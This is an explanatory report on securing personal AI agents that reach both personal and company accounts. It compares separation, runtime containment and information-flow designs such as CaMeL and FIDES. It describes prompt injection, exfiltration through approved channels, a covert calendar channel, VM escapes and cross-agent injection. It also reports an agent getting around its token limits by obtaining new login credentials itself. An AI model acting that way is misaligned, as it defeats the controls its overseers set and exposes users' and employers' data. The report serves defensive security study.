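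This advice gives only limited support for separating personal and company access. Much of it responds to vulnerabilities in one product, OpenClaw. According to IMDA, OpenCVE, a platform that tracks software vulnerabilities, had reported more than 400 of them by late April. An employer could reject OpenClaw for that reason and still accept a more secure agent with access to both kinds of account. Microsoft and the Chinese university also go further than separation and recommend keeping the agent out of a person's main accounts, both personal and company. That is sensible for an experiment, but it would leave Dana with an agent that can do little of what she wants. None of these organisations measured whether companies that separated access had fewer incidents.

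### The example of work profiles on phones

Employers faced a similar problem when staff began reading work email on their own phones. Android has addressed it since 2014 with the work profile, a separate area of the phone that the employer manages. The phone can hold two copies of the same mail app, each with its own account and stored data. The employer can stop people from copying text or files out of the work profile, and can delete the profile without touching the owner's photos and messages. On a phone the employee owns, the employer cannot read what is in the personal apps.

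Android enforces the division between personal and work profiles. When an app requests a file, the operating system checks which profile the app belongs to, and the app cannot override that check. A language model has no equivalent check within its working text. Once that text includes both a private email and a company document, the model receives them as one sequence and can use either in its next answer or action. Labels such as "personal" and "work" may influence the model, but they don't guarantee that it will keep the material apart. Notes in long-term memory have the same problem if the agent can retrieve all of them for any task.

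Dana could install one copy of an agent app in each profile. That would separate the files on her phone, but many agents keep their memory and connections on the vendor's servers. If she signed in to both copies with the same account, the vendor's system could combine her personal and work data, and Android couldn't prevent it. To get the protection of a work profile, she needs two accounts with separate memories and connections, and her employer should control the work account.

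Work profiles also show that separation can allow exceptions. Since Android 10, an employer can let a personal calendar app display events from the work calendar. The owner can then see the whole day in one place without giving personal apps general access to work data. The person looking at the screen still combines the information from the two sides, as Dana does when she reads both inboxes herself.

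### What separation costs

Some of the most useful tasks for a personal agent involve both personal and company accounts. Dana's agent needed both calendars to move a client call so that she could get to the dentist. It might also find a train receipt in her private mail and add it to a work expense claim, or check whether a family holiday clashes with a product launch. With separate agents, Dana would have to compare the calendars or move the receipt herself. IMDA describes this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and argues that users should accept the risks of broader access deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

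Doing such tasks by hand can also weaken the protection that separation provides. If Dana regularly copies long passages from her personal agent into her work agent, she also copies any malicious instructions they contain, though she has a chance to notice something odd.

Staff may use personal agents even if their company bans them. Sergey (2026) makes this argument for the security company Adversa AI in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, comparing the restrictions on OpenClaw with earlier bans on ChatGPT, which employees continued to use directly or through other services. Adversa has a commercial interest in companies securing agents instead of banning them, and the comparison does not show how many employees would ignore a ban. But a hidden agent is worse for the employer than one it knows about, because no one will review its permissions or withdraw its access when the employee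 leaves.

Chinese officials appear to expect some employees to deploy AI agents without approval. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that a draft published on 31 March covered these "shadow agents". The draft applied to open-source agents and excluded commercial ones, so it would not have covered an employee's use of a product such as Muse. On 1 July, the standards body released a guideline on deploying and using agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

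An employer can keep personal and company access apart without banning personal agents. It can provide a work agent good enough that employees don't need their own at work, and leave them free to use personal agents at home. It can also require an administrator's consent before any outside app receives powerful permissions on a work account, as Microsoft recommends. That would block an OAuth grant, but not an agent on Dana's home computer that uses a browser where she has signed in to her work account.

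Employers that want an agent to run on staff computers may struggle to find a suitable product. In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran locally and had security features suited to large companies, such as access based on job roles and detailed audit records. Their comparison was small and relied on published features, not security tests. Companies willing to use a server or cloud service have more choice.

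### A narrow channel between the two sides

Dana could recover some of the lost tasks by letting the agents share a small amount of information. To schedule a client call around her dentist appointment, the work agent needs only the fact that she is busy from two to three. It does not need the dentist's name, the text of the invitation or access to her private calendar. Common calendar services can already share free and busy times without other details.

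An attacker can do much less through such a channel. Someone who sends Dana a malicious invitation might make her look busy and lead the work agent to move a call. But the invitation's text would never reach the work agent, so the attacker could not use it to instruct the agent to send out customer files. The calendar service, which is ordinary software, should produce the list of times, because a summary written by the personal agent could include the attacker's instructions.

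One copy of a calendar that marks each half-hour of a 40-hour working week as free or busy can carry at most 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text. An attacker who controlled one agent and could see the resulting calendar might hide data in the pattern of busy times and send more with each update. Four updates a day could leak about 40 characters a day, enough for a password but not for a customer database. Fewer updates or longer slots would reduce the leak but make scheduling less convenient.

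Researchers are applying the same idea within individual agents. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes one agent that reads untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions, and another that can act but cannot read that material directly. The first passes the second compressed information, which is meant to keep what the task needs and drop what an attacker would need to take control. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses a stricter channel, in which the model that reads untrusted parts of the screen can return only values of a fixed type. The acting model can use these values but cannot see them. Both designs separate reading from acting rather than personal from company data, but a similar channel could connect Dana's two agents.

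A message can fit a restricted format and still contain false information. A field that accepts only an email address would block a paragraph of instructions but still accept an attacker's address, and the work agent could then send a confidential file there. A field for bank account numbers has the same weakness. Free and busy times are safer to accept because a false entry usually causes only a scheduling problem.

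Dana and her employer would both need to approve what the channel carries. She may not want the company to know that she is busy every Tuesday afternoon, and the company may not want an outside service to see when its staff meet. Both would also have to review the channel when the software changes, since PromptArmor found that connectors can gain new abilities within weeks. The channel could not support tasks that depend on the full text of private messages or company documents, so Dana would have to do those herself.

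## The case for containing the agent's runtime

Supporters of runtime containment would let one agent do such tasks for Dana, with both sets of accounts connected. They expect text from strangers to mislead the model sometimes, so they enforce limits with software the model cannot change. One example is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Another is a gatekeeper, a component outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each action the agent proposes.

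Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better models and filters have lowered the chance, but the possible damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. Containment limits how much damage a failure can do.

An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company does not leave security to the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's filters had nothing unusual to detect. A network filter could have blocked the transfer regardless of how Claude responded to the prompt, and a file boundary could have prevented Claude from reading the credentials.

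Agents also get around limits even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, Microsoft described an agent whose short-lived GitHub token expired during a test. The software around the agent should have decided what access it received next. Instead, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later. Microsoft responded to such failures by moving enforcement out of the agent.

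### One request through Muse

Suppose Dana has connected Muse to her private email and to her employer's customer records. A customer has sent a new phone number to her private email by mistake, and she asks Muse to find it and update the customer's record.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the system at its launch on 8 September. Dana's phone app connects to a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that only she and her Muse use. The machine stores her data and the credentials for every service she has connected.

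The machine keeps the agent's main software, tools and working files in a container called the runtime cell, and runs the services that handle security outside it. The cell has its own file system and can make only some kinds of request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only ordinary rights outside it.

Muse passes Dana's request to the language model, and separate models and classifiers inspect the traffic in both directions for threats such as prompt injection. The model then requests a search of her private mail. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, Muse uses surrogate tokens in place of real ones, so the cell does not hold the real token for the mail account.

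The search request goes to Sentinel, Meta's gatekeeper, which runs on the same virtual machine but outside the cell. Sentinel checks what Muse does through its connectors as well as its other network traffic. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for a policy that authorises the action and, if it finds none, asks the user. Dana has already allowed Muse to read her mail, so the search goes ahead. Software outside the cell inserts the real token only as the request crosses the network boundary on its way to the mail service.

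The mail service returns the customer's message, and Muse proposes an edit to the company record. Sentinel allows the edit if Dana has authorised it in advance, and otherwise asks her. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says she can see a complete record of what the agent has done and what it plans to do.

If the search also turns up a malicious email and the model tries to send the customer records to a stranger, each part of the design limits the damage in a different way.

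| Part of Muse | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine for each user | Muse reaching another user's data | Muse misusing anything in Dana's own machine |
| The runtime cell | Muse switching off the security services outside the cell | Muse changing or deleting files inside the cell |
| Credentials outside the cell | An attacker copying a working token or password from the cell | Muse misusing an account through a permitted request |
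| Sentinel | Muse contacting a new server without permission | Muse taking a harmful action that an existing policy allows |

These protections hold only if the software works as designed. Meta also calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that some of its decisions may depend on a model that can make mistakes.

The two zones separate the agent from its safeguards but leave Dana's private data together with her employer's. The customer's message and the company record both enter the cell, where the model reads them in the same working text. Giving each user a virtual machine mainly protects Dana and Meta's other users from each other.

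Meta expects some attacks to get through. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection sometimes got past the guardrails in tests before launch.

Meta also planned a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. That would stop Meta from reading Dana's data, but a misled agent could still misuse the data because it has to read it to do its work.

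### How Anthropic matches containment to the user

Anthropic uses three designs and chooses among them partly by how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do. In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot reach the user's own files, and the container's file system lasts only for the session.

Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's computer. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve its riskier actions, but found that they approved about 93% of requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

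Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not understand a computer command well enough to approve it. Its code runs in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, with access only to the folders the user selects and the services the user connects. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a more limited token for each session, and an administrator can cancel that token without cancelling the user's login.

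Anthropic initially ran the whole agent inside this virtual machine, but Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop out of the machine, while the code the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic argues that this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach. Meta, by contrast, keeps the loop in the cell.

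Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. It treats them like any other software the user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which to enable. An agent inside the virtual machine may therefore depend on tools that run outside it.

Containment can also make an agent harder for an employer to monitor. Security software on a company laptop cannot inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

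### Treating the agent as an untrusted user

An operating system keeps users out of each other's files by making programs ask the kernel for access. The kernel then checks whether the user has permission. Pirch and colleagues propose securing agents the same way. In their analogy, the model is the untrusted user and the agent's runtime is the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, and the model's working text corresponds to a computer's memory.

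Tests of this view covered four agents with different priorities. OpenClaw aims for broad functionality, IronClaw for security, and Nanobot for a codebase small enough for people to check. Nvidia's NemoClaw places an existing agent inside a more secure runtime. In all four, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that software may also be able to tamper with the controls. The two zones in Muse are a response to this kind of weakness.

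Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and using the agents securely took detailed technical knowledge. Pirch and colleagues still conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some capabilities remain insecure by design.

The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most to Dana, because an operating system can keep two programs' memory separate, but an agent's working text has no such divisions.

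A skill describes how to reach a goal and lets the model choose the tools, whereas an ordinary program contains fixed instructions. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the surrounding text, and an administrator cannot determine which permissions it needs just by reading it. Tools are easier to restrict because they are ordinary code.

### Permission manifests for tools

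Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as reading files or fetching web pages, to any agent that supports the standard. These servers often run on the user's computer with all the user's permissions. A maps tool may therefore be able to read Dana's files, even though it only needs to contact a maps service.

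*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server a manifest that lists the resources it may use, such as files, network addresses and secrets. The idea comes from Android, where apps declare the permissions they need. A separate program runs the server and enforces the manifest, so the server's code does not have to change. One example is a maps tool that looks harmless but secretly contacts an attacker's address. If the manifest lists only the real maps service, the connection to the attacker's address fails whether or not the model detects the attack.

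The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated manifests automatically from source code. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. They also confirmed that the system could express every permission their servers needed.

About one manifest in five therefore needed correction. If a manifest leaves out a necessary permission, someone will probably notice when the tool stops working. A manifest that grants too much is more dangerous, because the tool works normally and no one has a reason to check. The result also depends on which developers chose to reply, and they may not be typical.

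The researchers tested AgentBound against several malicious servers that represented different types of attack. It blocked most of the threats, including attempts to misuse system resources and to send data out. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

AgentBound cannot stop an attack that uses only permissions in the manifest, a limit that Bühler and colleagues call the "semantic gap". For example, a mail tool must be able to contact the mail service, so its manifest cannot prevent it from sending the wrong file. The researchers also excluded attacks that change only the model's reasoning or a tool's answer. A compromised calendar tool could falsely report to Dana's agent that she was free all afternoon without using any forbidden file or connection.

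A sandbox on Dana's computer also cannot control a connector that runs on its vendor's servers. Anthropic warns that such a connector can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, and PromptArmor's count shows how often connectors change.

### Failures of the contained core

Containment works only if the agent can't escape the virtual machine and the gatekeeper checks everything that leaves it. Researchers and engineers have found flaws in both Muse's virtual machine and its gatekeeper.

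*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on internal Meta documents and an anonymous source at the company. It reports that shortly before launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let an agent break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. Such an escape can also give access to other users' virtual machines, so it could expose Dana's data even if her agent had done nothing wrong.

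On 27 August, Meta's teams began an urgent effort to strengthen the system, which lasted several weeks. Muse launched to the public on 8 September, so some of the work apparently continued after the launch. The engineers fixed flaws, reduced the number of internal systems that agents could reach, and restricted the network addresses that the host computers could contact. The last two measures are useful even without a known flaw, because they limit what an attacker would gain from a future escape.

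Koebler's source said the rush to launch had produced "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse secure. Meta's engineers found these flaws before the public launch, so the flaws are evidence of weakness in the underlying design but don't show that any data was stolen.

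Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Meta uses, and at least one was related to a flaw that became known in July. This complicates a lesson Anthropic draws from its own products, where standard isolation software worked and most of the problems came from parts the company had built itself. Established software has had years of testing, but it still needs prompt updates, and one flaw in it can affect many companies at once.

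The core's second failure involved data leaving the virtual machine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported on 24 November that a chain of flaws, found by the security company NebuSec, had allowed a single malicious web page to reach private chats. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, adds that the page made Muse rewrite its own memories, and that Sentinel did not intervene as the chats went to an outside server.

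At launch, Meta promised that nothing Muse did would reach the internet unless Sentinel approved it. Sentinel must therefore have either approved the transfer or failed to check it. Either way, the safeguard failed in the situation it was meant for, when the agent had read hostile text.

Such a flaw would do more damage in an agent with access to both personal and company accounts. Dana's chats with Muse could include summaries of customer records and supplier contracts as well as details of her private affairs. An attacker who read those chats could learn what Muse had told her about company data without needing access to her employer's systems.

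### Failures around the core

An attacker who can imitate an agent's user may not need to break the agent's container, because even a well-contained agent has to take orders from its user. On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw that allowed this kind of imitation in Muse's Mac app. Malware running under the user's account could capture the token that controls the agent, without any special permission from the Mac's operating system (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). The malware could also insert instructions (The Hacker News, 2026, *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant*).

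Wardle used a compromised Muse session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The flaw depended on an undocumented app setting, which Meta removed from the public version within a day.

The attack required malware on the Mac, which could already have done considerable harm there. Controlling Muse extended the attacker's reach to other devices and accounts. It also made some of the containment irrelevant. The attacker didn't need to steal Dana's mail password from storage outside the cell if Muse would use it for anyone who held her session token.

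Columbus reports that company security teams have no central view of what Muse can access. If malware infected Dana's Mac, her employer might not know afterwards that customer records had been at risk, let alone which ones.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before containment had begun and before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the agent loaded settings from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted that project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading such material.

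What users and companies should do depends on whether a flaw is in the core or its surroundings. The vendor has to fix a flaw that allows an escape from the virtual machine, which may put people at risk even if they have done nothing unusual. A flaw in an app may also require users to update the app, remove malware and end existing sessions. Stronger isolation in the cloud would not have prevented the Mac attack.

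### Permitted messages with the wrong contents

Containment can work as designed and still let data out. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about its Cowork product. Cowork's network filter had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Hidden instructions in a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service, and the filter would allow the upload because the destination was approved.

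Anthropic fixed this by checking that the request uses the virtual machine's own session token, so an upload to someone else's account now fails. Anthropic also concluded that allowing an agent to contact a site means allowing it to use every function the site offers. By that standard, permission to use a mail service or a chat app is very broad.

*I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) shows how much can pass through a single permitted connection. James asked Muse to archive the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, and it did. The archive was about 2.7 gigabytes, or 6.8 when unpacked, and appeared to contain the whole file system of his session's environment, including memory files, logs and Muse's internal documentation. He did not demonstrate an escape from the container, but if Dana's agent had copied company files into its cell, the same kind of request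 could move them to her private Drive.

Her employer would probably object to that transfer, but it might not break any of Muse's rules. Dana has permission to open the files, Muse has permission to read them, and her Drive is an approved destination. A gatekeeper that checks each permission separately would allow the transfer.

The same problem arises when personal data moves into a company account. If the software executive's agent in Heaton's case had run in a sandbox that allowed it to use both the bank and Slack, the sandbox could have stopped it from contacting an unknown server. But posting the bank report in the company's own channel would have looked like normal work. To block the post, the gatekeeper would have needed a record that the text came from the executive's bank and a rule against sharing it with his colleagues.

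### Finer rules for the gatekeeper

Supporters of containment can reply that an agent does not need such broad permissions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. To update the customer's phone number, Dana could let Muse read her private mail and edit only that customer's record until the task is done.

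For that task, the agent would have one low-trust input and one high-privilege action, so there would be one route between them instead of the 30 in Dana's original arrangement. That count assumes that the task starts with fresh working text and that no planted memory affects it. Dana could also still give the agent tasks that involve both personal and company accounts, which strict separation would prevent.

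A gatekeeper can also check the details of an action. It could allow company files to go only to addresses already in the customer records, or limit a payment to the amount on an approved order. A limit of 20 megabytes per upload would have stopped James's archive, but it would not stop a bank statement or a customer list, which can be much smaller.

When an agent works across personal and company accounts, both the user and the employer have an interest in these rules. Dana controls the settings on her personal Muse, so her employer cannot make Sentinel block transfers to her private Drive. With Cowork, a company's administrators can restrict which folders the agent may open. An employer could also place a gatekeeper in front of its own systems that could block a request from Muse to download customer files, but it would have no access to what Muse had read in Dana's private inbox.

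Some rules could depend on what the agent has already read. If Muse has opened private mail during a task, Sentinel could require Dana's approval before it posts anything to a company channel. Such a rule might have caught the bank report, but it would also interrupt her for harmless posts, such as a message that she will be late. According to Axios, Meta's executives recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. To ask Dana only when a post contains private information, the gatekeeper would have to trace where each part of the post came from.

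## The case for letting data labels decide which actions are allowed

Information flow control does this tracing. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when a program copies the data or combines it with other data, and checks the label before an action uses the result. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1970s, and a research system called TaintDroid later used it to follow private data through Android apps. If agents used information flow control, Dana could keep one agent for home and work, and the software would block only the transfers and payments that break a rule.

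### How labels combine

A label gives the data's trust level and lists its permitted readers. The trust level is low if an outsider could have written the data. Dana's request to her agent has high trust, while a supplier's email has low trust. Her bank balance has high trust because it comes from the bank's own system, but Dana is its only permitted reader.

When software makes a new value from several others, the new value takes the lowest trust level among them and keeps only the readers they all permit:

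trust(new) = min(trust₁, trust₂, …)

readers(new) = readers₁ ∩ readers₂ ∩ …

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give an example. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that draws on both.

The agent's software runs two checks before an action. The trust check allows a high-privilege action only if the data behind it is trusted enough. The reader check allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

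Suppose Dana asks her agent to tell a Slack channel she shares with 40 colleagues whether she can cover the deposit for a team dinner. The agent looks up her balance and drafts a reply that mentions it. Because the draft draws on the balance, it inherits a label that lets only Dana read it, and the software blocks the post. Rounding the figure or replying with a plain "yes" would not help, because the new text would inherit the same label. Dana would have to release the answer herself. The same check would have stopped the bank report in Heaton's case. A message that she will be late, written from her request alone, has no such restriction, so the software posts it without asking her.

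Now suppose Dana asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. Her request has high trust, but the account number comes from the supplier's email, which has low trust. If her employer's policy requires a high-trust account number, the check blocks the payment. To go ahead, the agent needs the number from a high-trust source, such as a supplier record that accounts staff confirmed by phone. If the record and the email disagree, someone has to call the supplier, using a phone number that did not come from the email. The check can't tell a fraudulent change of account from a genuine one, but it prevents the agent from changing the account based on the email alone.

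Neither the reader check nor the trust check is enough by itself. Costa and colleagues point out that with the reader check alone, a malicious message can still trigger actions, although those actions can't send data to the wrong people. With the trust check alone, the agent can send data to people who aren't permitted to read it, but only when trusted data led to the decision, so the disclosure was probably intended.

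Reader lists also need care when one person has both work and private accounts. If a customer list names "Dana" as a permitted reader, the reader check lets the agent copy the list to her private Google Drive, where only she can open it. To prevent this, her employer would have to name her work account instead. But if her private letters likewise name only her private accounts, text that draws on both the letters and the customer list has no permitted readers, and the agent can't send it anywhere until someone relaxes its label. Strict labels can therefore recreate the separation between personal and company data for each value the agent handles.

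### Why labels spread through a model

In an ordinary program, the code shows which values go into each result. There is no such record for a language model's output, and anything in the model's context may have influenced it. The cautious solution is to give every output the combined label of everything the model has read, so after the agent reads one email from a stranger, everything it does next is labeled low-trust.

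Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted attacks, to measure the effect. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With cautious labels and policy checks, the same agent completed 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The checks stopped every attack, but few companies would keep an agent that failed so many tasks. Most newer designs try to recover the lost tasks by keeping low-trust text away from the model that chooses the actions.

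### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose Dana asks the agent to summarize a customer's latest message and send the summary to her colleague Priya.

1. The planning model receives Dana's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that finds the message, obtains a summary and emails it to Priya. It never sees the message.
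2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the message as a variable, along with a record of where the message came from and who may receive it.
3. A second model reads the message and writes the summary. This model has no tools, so a malicious instruction in the message can spoil the summary but can't send anything.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the summary's sources and permitted recipients against the policy for the email tool.

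If the message contains an instruction to forward the customer database, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no such step. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one, a property researchers call control-flow integrity.

CaMeL's fixed program protects the choice of actions, while its policies protect the data those actions use. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without policies, CaMeL does not check data flows at all. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this gap in a smart home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The owner asked the agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL produced the right plan, but an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the ID, so the attacker got access. A policy requiring a high-trust ID would have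 blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, because the real ID was in a message too.

### How CaMeL does with current models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents, with another agent coordinating them, and ran 949 attack cases per model. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent. The researchers set no data policies, so the improvement came from the fixed plans alone.

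The average includes large differences between models. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against an undefended GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are therefore too weak to show whether CaMeL helps the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger adaptive attacks, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

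The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included an attacker's instruction, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the third agent treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

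Dana could run into the same problem if her personal agent wrote requests to her work agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that agents send each other an instruction that the receiving planner can read and a separate set of labelled values that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

CaMeL lowered completion of 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The safer way of passing messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If Dana asks her agent to "do whatever the customer needs", the planner has to guess what the customer needs. Some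 plans also continued with the wrong data, for example when an agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned nearby ones.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, because they had to cover pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

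An attacker can also steer such an agent without adding a step to its plan. Many plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice in an advertisement can lead the agent to click through to a malicious site. It is hard to write a policy that prevents this, because a click might close a notice, delete data or log in. CaMeL is therefore a better fit for agents that use OAuth grants and well-defined tools than for agents that browse with a person's saved sessions.

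### Three other designs

FIDES, a Microsoft design by Costa and colleagues, chooses one action at a time. The software passes the planner any result that would not lower the trust level of its working text, and replaces the rest with placeholders. The planner might receive an email's arrival time but not its contents. It can also send an isolated model a yes-or-no question about hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer and put an unwanted meeting in Dana's calendar.

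*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system of two agents with different access tokens. The trusted agent can use all of the user's accounts but sees placeholders instead of untrusted text. The untrusted agent reads the text, and its token may allow web searches but not access to private files. Before untrusted data is used in a privileged action, the software shows the user the text, its source and the proposed action, then asks whether to continue. The user can also allow the trusted agent to follow instructions in the text, which is useful for an installation guide but risky if the guide is fake.

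Ji and colleagues' SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules on every program. It labels whole tools, agents and databases rather than individual values. As an agent works, SEAgent records which sources supplied data to it and which tool it used next, and compares these paths with its rules. One rule blocks any path from an unverified outside source to a tool that can change something important, and another blocks sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool.

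A similar rule could block the path from Dana's bank to her company's Slack channels. But SEAgent can't identify which part of a message came from the bank, so once the agent had checked her balance, the rule would also block a note that she would be late. To limit such errors, SEAgent clears the agent's working text and the record of paths after each round. A memory component then retrieves relevant items together with their sources, so that old data can't be treated as new and trusted.

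### Results and running costs

| Design | Attack results, without and with the design | Tasks completed, without and with the design | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% and 0.2%, five models | 21.6 points lower with CaMeL (AssetOpsBench) | Not measured |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | 152 and 0 successful attacks, GPT-4o | 84% and 50% | Extra model calls, not measured |
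| Prompt Flow Integrity (Kim and colleagues) | 39–81% and 0% of tasks, four models | 81% and 62% | 63% more time, 88% more money |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | 39.1% and 0% | 73% and 68% (API-Bank, with memory) | About a third more tokens and up to three times the time |

The attack results come from AgentDojo or Peters-Gill and colleagues' adaptation of it. The FIDES completion figures are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the researchers used different models, attacks and scoring.

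FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on its policy checks. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded despite the placeholders, because the planner could still open a hidden text and act on it. The placeholders mainly help the agent finish more tasks under the checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's under the same checks. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, it was 16 points higher.

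The FIDES test also used labels that favoured the system. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the benchmark could come from data labelled as trusted. A company labelling its own mail and files would have no list of attacks to work from.

Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and included attacks that supply false data without giving an instruction. They counted an attack as stopped if the software alerted the user, because the user might refuse. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore doesn't account for users who approve alerts by habit, who would get less protection. Users would see an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 if the agent asked before every tool call.

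The extra security raised the average cost of an AgentDojo task from 1.6 to 3.0 cents and the time from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds. On a second benchmark, which involved running commands on a computer, time and cost more than tripled. When the untrusted agent couldn't answer a question, the trusted agent kept trying more commands.

Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent stopped every attack on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, but they measured how well it completed ordinary work on API-Bank, a separate set of 214 tasks. The completion figures therefore don't measure how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. Without the memory component, SEAgent took about as long as an ordinary agent, and its accuracy was slightly higher on some groups of tasks and lower on others. Most of the overhead in the table comes from the memory component, which added a fixed amount of work to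 short conversations. In longer simulated travel and mortgage conversations, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the comparison system.

### Labels that last between tasks

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test how the agent handles data saved from earlier tasks. In August, Girrens and Wang (2026) studied this problem in *SPA*, using an example similar to Dana's payment. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

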